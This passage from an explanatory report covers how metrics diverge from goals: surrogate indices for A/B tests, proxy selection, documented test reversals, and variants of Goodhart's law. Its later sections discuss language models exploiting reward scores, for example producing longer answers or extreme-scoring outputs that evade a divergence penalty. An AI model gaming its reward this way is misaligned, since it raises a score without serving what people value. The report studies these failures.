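But My Wellness Check had 78 items, while the standard scales had 16 and 14. Extra items tend to raise this figure even when they add nothing useful, because some will match differences between respondents by chance. So a lead of 0.02 is not evidence that the local questions predict better than the Warwick-Edinburgh scale. Students were more satisfied with the long questionnaire, however, rating it 6.9 out of 10, against 6.2 and 5.9 for the standard scales.

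Prediction is a poor test of whether a questionnaire leads to useful action. The furniture programme is better evidence, but van der Maden and colleagues do not report whether it improved anyone's wellbeing.

The main argument for standard scales is that they allow comparison. If many universities ask the same questions, each can see whether its students are doing unusually badly, and can track trends by repeating the questions every year. Questions about desks at home are little use for comparison with a university whose students live in halls, and they become much less useful when staff return to the office.

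The two kinds of question serve different purposes, so it makes sense to use both, as van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert recommend in their Positive AI design method. To study social connection, for instance, designers would combine an established scale with questions about how often people interact and how good those interactions are. The method has five phases: learning what wellbeing means for a system's users, making it measurable, designing changes, building and testing them, and repeating the process.

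The method draws on IEEE 7010, an engineering standard for assessing how AI and other autonomous systems affect wellbeing. The standard calls for repeated assessment, indicators from several areas of life and the involvement of the people affected. Van der Maden and colleagues say the standard does not show designers how to use the results to improve a product, and their method is meant to do so. When novice designers tried the method, experts rated their ideas moderately high for feasibility and likely benefit. The experts rated only proposals, so their ratings cannot show that the method improves wellbeing.

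Another difficulty is that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems optimise quickly (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024, *Positive AI*). A recommendation algorithm could change many times between two wellbeing surveys, so in the meantime it would have to rely on a proxy that can be measured more often.

### Who chooses the metric?

In Goals-Signals-Metrics, the product team decides the goals. Users provide data, and sometimes opinions, but the method gives them no role in deciding what counts as success.

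Jacobs and Wallach argue that technical definitions can hide disagreements about values. Their best-known example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An investigation found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company that made it replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a score like this cannot meet both standards of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate that choice openly as a question of values, because the defendants it affects probably could not follow it in mathematical form.

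Participatory methods bring the people affected into the design of the measure. The Delft team consulted students, staff, counsellors and policy-makers, and watched people fill in draft questionnaires in more than 20 sessions. It added the questions about home workspaces because of what staff said. Van der Maden and colleagues contrast this with Facebook, where they say developers decided for themselves what made social interactions "meaningful".

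Guerdan and colleagues describe a smaller example, in which a data scientist worked with vets to define animal diseases in medical records. They checked which animals the definition had misclassified, revised it and checked again, 20 to 30 times. The vets' expertise let them correct errors that the data scientist could not have found alone.

These cases show that consultation can uncover problems and improve definitions, but not how much it adds. The Delft experiment cannot separate the effect of consultation from that of a longer questionnaire with more topical questions. A fairer comparison would use a questionnaire of the same length, about the same university, that researchers wrote without consulting anyone. Consultation also did not give staff and students control of the system. They helped choose the questions, but the university's management decided which answers to act on.

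## How do designers check that a short-term measure predicts the outcome they want?

Outcomes other than wellbeing can also change too slowly for the systems that depend on them. An online platform wants people to be using or paying for its service months or years from now, but it usually decides whether to keep a change after days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. It puts the typical A/B test at between three days and three months. In its standard example, a company changes its ranking algorithm, collects seven days of clicks, likes and return visits, and wants to know how many people will use the service each day in six months.

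Longer tests tie up users whom other teams need for their own tests, and they delay changes that may well be good. But early results can mislead. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways this happens. In a novelty effect, people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, so the early result is too high. In a primacy effect, people need time to get used to a change before they benefit from it, so the early result is too low. When Pinterest tested notification badges, daily users rose by 7 per cent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent.

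### Surrogates and the surrogate index

A surrogate is a short-term measure used to predict a treatment's effect on a long-term outcome. The term comes from medicine, where a cancer trial may measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. A "treatment" can be anything an experiment changes, such as a page's layout. In the formulas below, S is the surrogate and Y is the long-term outcome. Y may be only a proxy for the intended outcome, V, as when a platform wants satisfied users but records whether they come back.

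A good surrogate S must do more than correlate with Y. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the stricter condition that, once we know a person's S, knowing whether they had the treatment must not help us predict their Y. If S is tumour size, for example, patients with tumours of the same size must have the same prospects whether or not they took the drug. This generally requires that the treatment affects Y only through S and that no unmeasured factor influences both S and Y.

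A single measure rarely meets this condition, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They need two sets of data. One is an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term measures, and the other is a set of records with the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. From the records they calculate the surrogate index, h, which is the average long-term outcome among people with given short-term results, s, and given background characteristics, x:

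h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-term effect is then:

Effect on Y = (average h with the treatment) − (average h without it)

Suppose a school system wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils finish high school, but so far has only test scores. In an experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The index therefore predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The figures are invented, but Athey and colleagues use the same example. The weights come from the older records, so nobody has to choose them by judgement.

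The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that chance alone decides who gets the treatment among people with the same background. A randomised experiment ensures this. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition. Comparability means that the short-term measures predict the outcome equally well in the records and in the experiment. Smaller classes might break the surrogacy assumption by improving pupils' behaviour or persistence, which could affect their later lives without changing their test scores.

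A team with only these two sets of data can't test surrogacy, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues could test it because they had nine years of results from a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. The first six quarters of employment data gave a good estimate of the effect over all nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than those from using the long-term results directly. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have passed tests like this.

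However, a precise estimate can still be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tried a surrogate index on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The estimate was off by about 25 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 95. A statistical check for the problem detected it in only 11 per cent of samples. Chen recommends correcting the predictions with data from customers whose long-term outcomes are already known. This works if those customers are typical of the rest, but the people who joined first may not be.

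The surrogate index estimates what happens after a job-training course ends, but a platform usually keeps a successful product change, which goes on affecting people after the test. Huang and colleagues therefore predict one period at a time, treating the change as still in force. In two experiments on the Chinese platform WeChat, each with more than a million users, their method cut the error from bias by about 60 per cent compared with simpler forecasts.

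### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

Sometimes a treatment raises a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, but still makes the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The table shows an invented example, in which a subscription service sends daily alerts to 1,000 subscribers and compares them with 1,000 others.

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
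|---|---|---|
| Active in the first week | 500 | 700 |
| Active, and still subscribed after a year | 400 (80%) | 420 (60%) |
| Inactive in the first week | 500 | 300 |
| Inactive, and still subscribed after a year | 200 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| All still subscribed after a year | 600 | 510 |

The alerts made 200 more people active, and in both groups active people were more likely to stay than inactive people. From the percentages in the left-hand column, the service would predict 700 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4 = 680 subscribers after a year, a gain of 80, but it loses 90. The alerts annoyed both the people who opened the app because of them and the people who didn't, and a count of active users doesn't measure that annoyance. Prentice's condition fails because active people with alerts were less likely to stay than active people without them.

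*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a paper on medical surrogates, passes on three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that can help a team spot the danger:

- Could the treatment harm the outcome in a way that bypasses the surrogate, as the alerts did?
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? People with a lot of free time may use an app heavily both this week and next year, in which case getting busy people to open it this week won't make them stay.
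- Could the treatment raise the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on it in others? Alerts might mostly reach people who would have stayed anyway.

Answering these questions takes knowledge of the treatment and the people, and the answers are matters of judgement.

The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the trial tested whether suppressing those beats would save lives. It compared two drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in 1,498 patients, according to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. In the trial's final count, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent).

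The drugs suppressed the extra beats, so a doctor who monitored only those would have thought the treatment was working. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that when patients on active drugs had a dangerous heart rhythm or a loss of blood supply to the heart, they were more likely to die of it. The organisers stopped both drugs in 1989, and in 1992 they ended a follow-up trial of a third drug because of a similar excess of deaths.

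### Sensitivity and agreement

A surrogate that agrees well with the long-term outcome may still be useless in a short test if it barely responds to product changes. For many companies, the outcome they ultimately care about, often called the "north star", is the number of daily users or the share of subscribers who stay. Most product changes affect these so little that a normal test can't separate the effect from chance, so teams look for a surrogate that responds more readily.

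In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 tests on a recommendation system at Google. They measured sensitivity by how often a metric showed a statistically significant change, and agreement by how closely its changes correlated with the later effect on daily users. More sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the later effect. The early count of daily users agreed best with the later count but was the least sensitive of the 70.

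The team's method tries many weighted averages of the metrics. It discards an average if another does better on sensitivity or agreement and no worse on the other. People then choose one of the remaining averages, which are called "Pareto optimal". In over 500 later tests, the chosen proxy produced significant results 8.5 times as often as the early count of daily users. When there was a significant long-term effect, the proxy detected it 72 per cent of the time, against about 40 per cent for the early count. The proxy never moved in the opposite direction to the long-term effect in those tests, and did so in under 1 per cent of tests in other analyses. However, "long-term" here means the last week of a 30-day test.

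The best proxy also depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, express this in a formula:

Quality = r / √(1 + noise / spread)

Here r is the correlation, across tests, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The noise is the chance variation in a single test's estimate, and the spread is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from test to test. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, so a test with 20 times as many users has a twentieth of the noise. The table uses invented figures to show how this affects two proxies.

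| Proxy | r | Noise / spread, small test | Quality, small test | Quality, test 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test because noise obscures the signal in return visits, but return visits are a much better guide in the large test.

A team that can measure both a proxy and its north star can combine them and adjust the weight given to each. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines clicks, the proxy, with plays for a Netflix programme meant to get people to play more titles. Across 15 tests, clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. The best blend used only clicks when each version had fewer than about two million users. With five million users per version, it gave clicks and plays roughly equal weight, and with 25 million, it gave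 plays about 90 per cent of the weight.

Chou's simulations also show why a bad proxy can be more dangerous in a large test. Suppose a new thumbnail gets more clicks but no more plays. A small test might miss the extra clicks, but a large one has less noise and will almost certainly detect them. A team that looks only at clicks is therefore more likely to launch the useless change after a large test.

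### Why a proxy can look better than it is

To find r, a team has to check whether changes that raised the proxy in past tests also raised the long-term outcome. Plotting one estimated effect against the other can be badly misleading, because both estimates come from the same users.

Suppose a test by chance puts slightly more of the enthusiastic users in one group. That group will click more and come back more, even if the change being tested does nothing. Across hundreds of tests, these chance differences create a correlation between clicks and return visits that isn't caused by the product changes.

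Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. The true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of only 0.2, while the noise in their measurements has twice the variance and a correlation of 0.7. A team would therefore see a correlation of (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53, which makes a weak proxy look fairly good. They call the example exaggerated, but many of the proxies in their real data had noise correlations of around 0.6.

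Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple way to expose the problem. Randomly reshuffling which users count as treated removes any real effect, so any correlation that remains must come from noise. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random into two halves, then compare the treatment's effect on the proxy in one half with its effect on the outcome in the other. This works because the two halves have the same true effects but different noise. Chou did this with the Netflix data and found that it made little difference, probably because those tests had millions of users.

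### How often do short tests give the wrong answer?

Most experts at the 2026 workshop did not think that effects commonly change sign between the short run and the long run. They also agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the target itself, which Sigerson and colleagues call an "autosurrogate". For example, a company that cares about daily users in six months can count daily users this week. An elaborate index may predict slightly better, but managers want to know why a number changed, and they lose trust in a measure that nobody can explain.

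*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed public evidence on how well short-term measures predict longer-term results. The tests compared 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. For each version, the team used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. They then checked whether the predicted and actual averages led to the same conclusion about whether the version was better, worse or not clearly different. They report that the conclusions matched about 95 per cent of the time. The 14-day method never favoured a version that proved significantly harmful at 63 days.

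That figure needs some care, because always predicting "no clear difference" would have been right for about 79 per cent of the versions at 63 days. The two-week method predicted "no clear difference" for about 86.5 per cent of versions, so the two sets of verdicts must have differed in at least 7.5 per cent of cases, and the true agreement can't have been above 92.5 per cent. Some of that agreement was also automatic, because the first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average.

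The two-week method found 65 per cent of the versions that were significantly better at two months. Of the versions it picked, 79 per cent were significantly better at two months. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method is worthwhile because a company would need about 53 per cent more tests to find as many improvements, but shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many. The argument holds only if the extra tests are cheap and the company has enough good ideas to test.

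Studies at other companies also found few reversals. In *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) checked three common proxies at the video platform ShareChat, including daily users and time spent, and found that none had contradicted the north star metric in past tests. Microsoft reported that it could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

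Autosurrogates work poorly in some cases. A travel site can't learn much from a week of bookings, because people rarely book, and a company that has made a radical change can't assume that early behaviour will last. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a firm that wanted to choose which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing them by their revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the firm's existing practice. A surrogate index gave estimates of the average effect that matched the 18-month results after only a month of data.

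The experts preferred to build surrogates from past experiments rather than from records of ordinary use, where keen users skew the results. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary records sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong. But few companies have run enough long experiments to build a surrogate from them alone.

### Four tests that changed direction

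The results of some well-documented tests did reverse. The table draws on Sigerson and colleagues and on an earlier workshop written up in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications | They spent less time on Facebook | After a year, they spent more time than the comparison group |
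| Facebook ranked some users' feeds with fewer quality rules | After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active overall |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results | They put more effort into rewording their searches | They gradually came back less often |

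In each case, people seem to have needed time to learn that the service had become better or worse. Someone who sees more clickbait may click on it for months before deciding that Facebook is a waste of time. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) recalls that usage came back "little by little" in the notification test. The company's data scientists had kept the test going for a year on a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. If they had stopped while usage was down, they would have concluded that sending fewer notifications drove users away. The Bing test resembles the bug that raised Bing's queries and revenue, but this time the researchers followed people for long enough to see them drift away.

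All four reversals involve the quality or relevance of what people see. The experts named this as one of three areas where reversals are more common, so these four are hard to dismiss as rare accidents. The other two areas were games that press players to spend money until they leave, and some tests of prices. An average over all tests is therefore a poor guide for a team about to loosen its rules on clickbait. What people click on may differ most from what they value when a change affects quality or relevance.

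The length of a study also matters. YouTube's watch time had recovered by three months, and the Facebook reversals took a year or more to appear, so a two-month study could easily have missed both. The Netflix study stopped at 63 days.

### Breaking a proxy that used to work

A short-term measure can pass every check on past data and then stop predicting the outcome because a team starts optimizing for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company whose past tests show that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days. The team then sends users a notification every seven days, which may raise 7-day engagement without raising 60-day engagement.

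People now open the app on day 7 because a notification prompts them to, and the 7-day figure goes up. No notification is due on day 60, so they have no new reason to open the app then. Earlier tests that raised the 7-day figure presumably did so by making the service more useful, which also kept people coming back. The notification raises the figure without making the service more useful, so the old correlation no longer applies. If the team tries enough ideas and keeps whatever raises the 7-day figure, it may well end up with something like this without meaning to cheat.

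For this reason, the experts generally agreed that a surrogate works only for the kinds of tests used to validate it. One that predicts the effects of ranking changes may not predict the effects of notifications well. They also agreed that even a few long experiments are worth running, because there is no other way to check a surrogate. Google's team recalculates its proxy every five or six months. Zito and colleagues also recommend keeping a group of users who receive none of the changes launched because they improved the proxy. If the proxy works, everyone else should gradually do better than that group on the north star.

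### How far does the evidence reach?

The finding that reversals are rare rests largely on experts' memories and a small number of published studies. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. They think the public literature exaggerates reversals, because a reversal makes a better story. But there is also a bias toward undercounting them, because companies tend to stop a test early when the results look bad and never learn whether the change would have turned out well. This would have happened with Facebook's notification test if the team had stopped it early.

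More than half of the workshop paper's authors list a technology company as their employer, and the Netflix and Google studies come mainly from the companies' own staff. These researchers' judgement is valuable because they know about thousands of tests that outsiders never see. But they also have reason to believe in short tests, since their companies depend on them, and outsiders can't check most of the data. Even the reversals are poorly documented in public. The YouTube figures come from a quotation in a business book, and the two-year Facebook result comes from a book by a journalist.

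The biggest gap is between Y and V. In nearly all of this research, the long-term outcome is whether people keep using a service or how much they spend, and the viewer who regrets being up at 3 a.m. can count as a success by either measure. Platforms could test their surrogates against users' wellbeing instead, but this would require much larger or longer tests than the ones they already find too expensive. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect wellbeing or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect.

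## Why can raising a measure fail to improve the outcome, or make it worse?

A notification that arrives every seven days can raise a metric, M, without improving the intended outcome, V. Goodhart's law predicts failures like this but doesn't explain them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the explanations into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but separating them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

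### Four ways for a metric to come apart from its purpose

In the regressional variety, M equals V plus some error, so selecting for a high M also selects for a high error. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but *Building less-flawed metrics* points out that the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest. The relationship between height and skill is the same for very tall people as for everyone else, but it is imperfect, and the imperfection matters most at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variety unavoidable for any inexact metric.

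In the extremal variety, selection pushes M to values where the observed relationship no longer holds. The rule may have been too simple and fitted to a narrow range of data, or a different process may take over at the extreme. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned from towers could mislead someone flying a turbine on a very long cable. The enormous submarine in Battleship Numberline probably belongs here, since the link between play and learning was observed in ordinary versions of the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the relationship can change sharply.

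The causal variety occurs when someone acts on the system and the action itself breaks the link between M and V. A company that builds windmills where the wind is strongest may build so many that they slow the wind, even if it understood the original relationship perfectly. More often, people mistake a correlation for a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model's answers, where length might correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Favouring longer answers then makes them longer without making them more informative. The surrogate paradox can arise from the same mistake.

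In the adversarial variety, someone with different goals responds to the metric. The usual example is a story about colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story with some caution, but it shows how a reward can give people a reason to raise M in a way the authorities had not considered.

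### Picking the best of 1,000 options

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a company has 1,000 designs and measures each of them once, with

M = V + error

where V and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The company picks the design with the highest M.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. M is the sum of two such variables, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, and the winning M averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and the error play identical parts in the sum, so on average each contributes half. The winner's expected V is therefore about 2.3. When the variances differ, the general formula for independent normal variables with an average of 0 is:

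Expected V = M × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of error)

An even split is also the most likely, because large values are so rare under a normal distribution. A V of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as a V of 4.6 with no error.

The winner's V is on average only half its M, but it is still a very good choice. A design picked at random would have an expected V of 0, and a company that could observe V directly would get 3.24, so selecting on M achieves about 70 per cent of the possible gain. The company will be disappointed when the real improvement is smaller than the measured one, even though nobody has cheated and the metric is as accurate as before.

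*Embedded Agency* suggests that this variety is the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Here that means halving every score to allow for the error it probably contains. This corrects the forecast but leaves the same design ranked first. A Bayesian correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one design scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 because the company tested it on four times as many users. The formula gives an expected V of 4 × 1/2 = 2.0 for the first and 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4 for the second, so the company should choose the second design despite its lower score.

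### When the winner is mostly error

Halving the score works because normally distributed errors are hardly ever extreme. In heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of financial returns, the chance of an extreme value falls so slowly as values get larger that a single value can dwarf all the others.

Suppose the error instead follows a Pareto distribution in which the smallest possible error is 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One error in 1,000 is above 10. V still follows a normal distribution, and a V above even 5 turns up only about once in 3.5 million draws. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the median of the largest of K such errors:

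Median = (1 − 2^(−1/K))^(−1/3)

For 1,000 options this comes to about 11.3, compared with 3.2 for a standard normal error. The winner's M is therefore typically about 11.5. An even split, with V and the error both at 5.75, is now about a million times less likely than a V of 0 with an error of 11.5. In effect, the company has picked the design with the largest error, and mediocre designs are as likely as good ones to have large errors.

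The table shows the winner's average V under both kinds of error.

| Options compared | Winner's M, normal error | Winner's V, normal error | Winner's V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With normal error, comparing more designs always finds a better one. With heavy-tailed error, V peaks at about 1.2 when the company compares roughly 20 designs, then falls back towards the average as it compares more. An ordinary check of the two metrics would not have revealed this problem, because the heavy-tailed one has the higher correlation with V across all designs (0.76 against 0.71). Its error has a smaller variance, 0.75, and nearly all of the problem comes from a few designs with the highest scores.

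Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider the average V of all options whose M is above a threshold, and let the threshold rise. If the error is independent of V, heavy-tailed and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, this average returns to the average V of all options. If the error is independent of V and its tail is light enough, and V has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

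Kwa and colleagues also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a language model against a score usually add a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour. When scores have heavy tails, a model can raise its average score by any amount by producing extreme-scoring outputs slightly more often, which incurs almost no penalty. If the heavy tail comes from error, V need not improve at all. They prove that such solutions exist but don't claim that training will usually find them. Picking the best of a fixed number of outputs is less vulnerable to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this method avoids its severe form for one class of heavy-tailed scores, though that class excludes the Pareto distribution in the example.

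Capping the score would remove the extreme values, which is sometimes harmless. But Kwa and colleagues note that for a system that trades shares, the extreme gains and losses are real. A capped score would give the system no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Benign, weak and strong effects

Even light-tailed error can be dangerous if its size depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution and M equals V except when V is between −1 and 1. In that range, M has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of V, so the metric has no bias. Yet options with a V above 1 get no boost from error, so as the threshold for M rises, the options above it are increasingly middling ones with large positive errors. The average V of the options above the threshold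 therefore falls towards 0.

The result is worse if the options with the noisiest measurements are bad ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that when normally distributed error is largest at low V, picking the option with the highest M from a large enough pool can do worse than picking at random. For example, if the least reliable suppliers also had the least reliable ratings, a buyer who chose the top-rated supplier out of thousands would probably get a bad one whose rating was far too high by chance.

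*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes of pushing M ever higher. The last column gives conditions under which this paper or earlier research has shown that each occurs.

| Effect | What happens to V | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | V approaches its maximum, and M still tells the top options apart | V has a heavy tail and the independent error a light one |
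| Benign | V keeps rising, but M and V become almost uncorrelated among the top options | V and the error are both normal, with more variance in V |
| Weak | V stays below some level short of its maximum | V has a light tail and the independent error a heavy one |
| Strong | V falls to its minimum | The error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger where V is lower |

The example with 1,000 designs and normal error is benign. Its two variances are equal, but when V and the error are independent, the result is benign whichever variance is larger. M would be little use for ranking the very highest scorers against each other, but anyone who picked from that group would still do well. This loss of correlation matches Strathern's "ceases to be a good measure" without harming V.

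Researchers define a "strong" Goodhart effect differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the effect strong when M and V become negatively correlated among the top options. This happens with independent Pareto-type errors, where V first rises and then falls back to its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi class the same case as weak because V does not fall to its minimum. An effect that is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition can therefore leave people no worse off than if they had chosen at random.

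V can end up far below average only if the error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which V falls without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. Only the tail of the error changes with V, and it is thickest where V is lowest. A designer who checked the metric for bias and uneven noise would therefore miss the problem.

### What happens to the things a metric leaves out

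A metric can also cause trouble by omitting some of what people value, even if it records the rest perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a model in which people value several features of the world, the metric covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them.

Suppose a school has 100 hours to divide between maths and art. People value both, and each extra hour of a subject adds less than the one before:

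V = √(hours of maths) + √(hours of art)

The district tests only maths, so M = √(hours of maths). Software plans the timetable and keeps any change that raises M.

| Hours of maths | Hours of art | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the software does some good, because the school was teaching too little maths. Moving the next 30 hours cancels that gain, and moving the last 20 does serious damage, even though M rises throughout. The software cuts art only because moving an hour from art to maths raises M. This is true of every hour of art, so the timetable with the highest M has none.

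Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this argument. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum there. They point out that this needn't be bad overall. A school that started with 10 hours of maths, no art and 90 unused hours would gain a great deal from the same software.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which harm is unlimited. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is plausible when, the more people have of each feature, the less additional amounts matter and the more resources they take to produce. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Hours of art can't go below zero, so in the example V never falls below 10, but a company's debts or a river's pollution can get much worse before reaching a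 limit. When both conditions hold, V eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the metric includes and however the system searches.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Users' attention and screen space limit how far the system can advance all four together. If its metric covers only revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises for a while, then falls as the system takes resources from diversity and wellbeing. The same happens with every other pair of goals, so choosing a different pair doesn't solve the problem.

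The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that features compete, so that more of any feature always uses up some of the shared resource. Real features sometimes support each other. If art lessons helped pupils concentrate and so raised their maths scores, the software would keep some art to raise M, though perhaps less than people wanted. The theorem is most worrying for features that use resources without raising the metric.

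### When is it safe to maximise a proxy?

Heavy-tailed error causes harm only if the search covers enough options to reach the tail. In the earlier example, the company's metric worked well for choosing among 20 designs but would have been nearly useless for choosing among a million. Most of the theorems describe what happens as the threshold or the number of options grows without limit. A team testing a few dozen versions of a page is far from those conditions, but software that generates and scores its own options may get much closer.

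*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of search, in which an AI system understands its environment fully and finds the exact maximum of a fixed metric based only on outcomes. It also assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless to people, so an agent with an arbitrary goal would almost certainly produce a bad one. Under conditions like these, making the metric safe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is harmless, because reaching the extreme outcomes takes skill. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something useful. The proof concerns a perfect maximiser, so it doesn't show how close a real system could come to one before the danger began.

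Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to keep a partial metric safe. One is to hold constant the features the metric omits. In the timetable example, if the software must leave 80 hours for art, it can raise M only by making better use of the other 20, so any gain in M is also a gain in V. But designers would have to protect features they may not have thought of.

The other remedy is to move in small steps and keep changing the metric. At 20 hours of maths and 80 of art, one more hour of maths adds about twice as much value as one more hour of art, so the school should measure maths for now. At 50 hours each, maths no longer has this advantage, and the school should stop or choose a new metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method produces steady improvement if the metric covers the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and if people can revise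 the metric before the system has gone too far. They also assume that the system wastes nothing. Software that cancelled ten hours of art to gain a minute of maths would do harm even in a small step.

Maximising a proxy is also fairly safe when its error has a light tail and is about the same size for good and bad options. But designers seldom know how the error is distributed, since finding out requires measuring V. They usually have only a correlation between M and V in past data.

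### Why a high correlation does not settle the matter

A correlation describes the whole range of past options, but a maximiser picks from the highest-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues simulated picking the best of up to 512 options with several kinds of error. With the heavier-tailed errors, V eventually fell at all six correlation levels tested. A higher correlation made the fall smaller and later but did not prevent it. In another simulation, where bad options had noisier scores, a metric with a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent still failed.

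El-Mhamdi and Hoang put a rough number on how selective one can afford to be. For a correlation of r, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the options than:

√(1/r² − 1)

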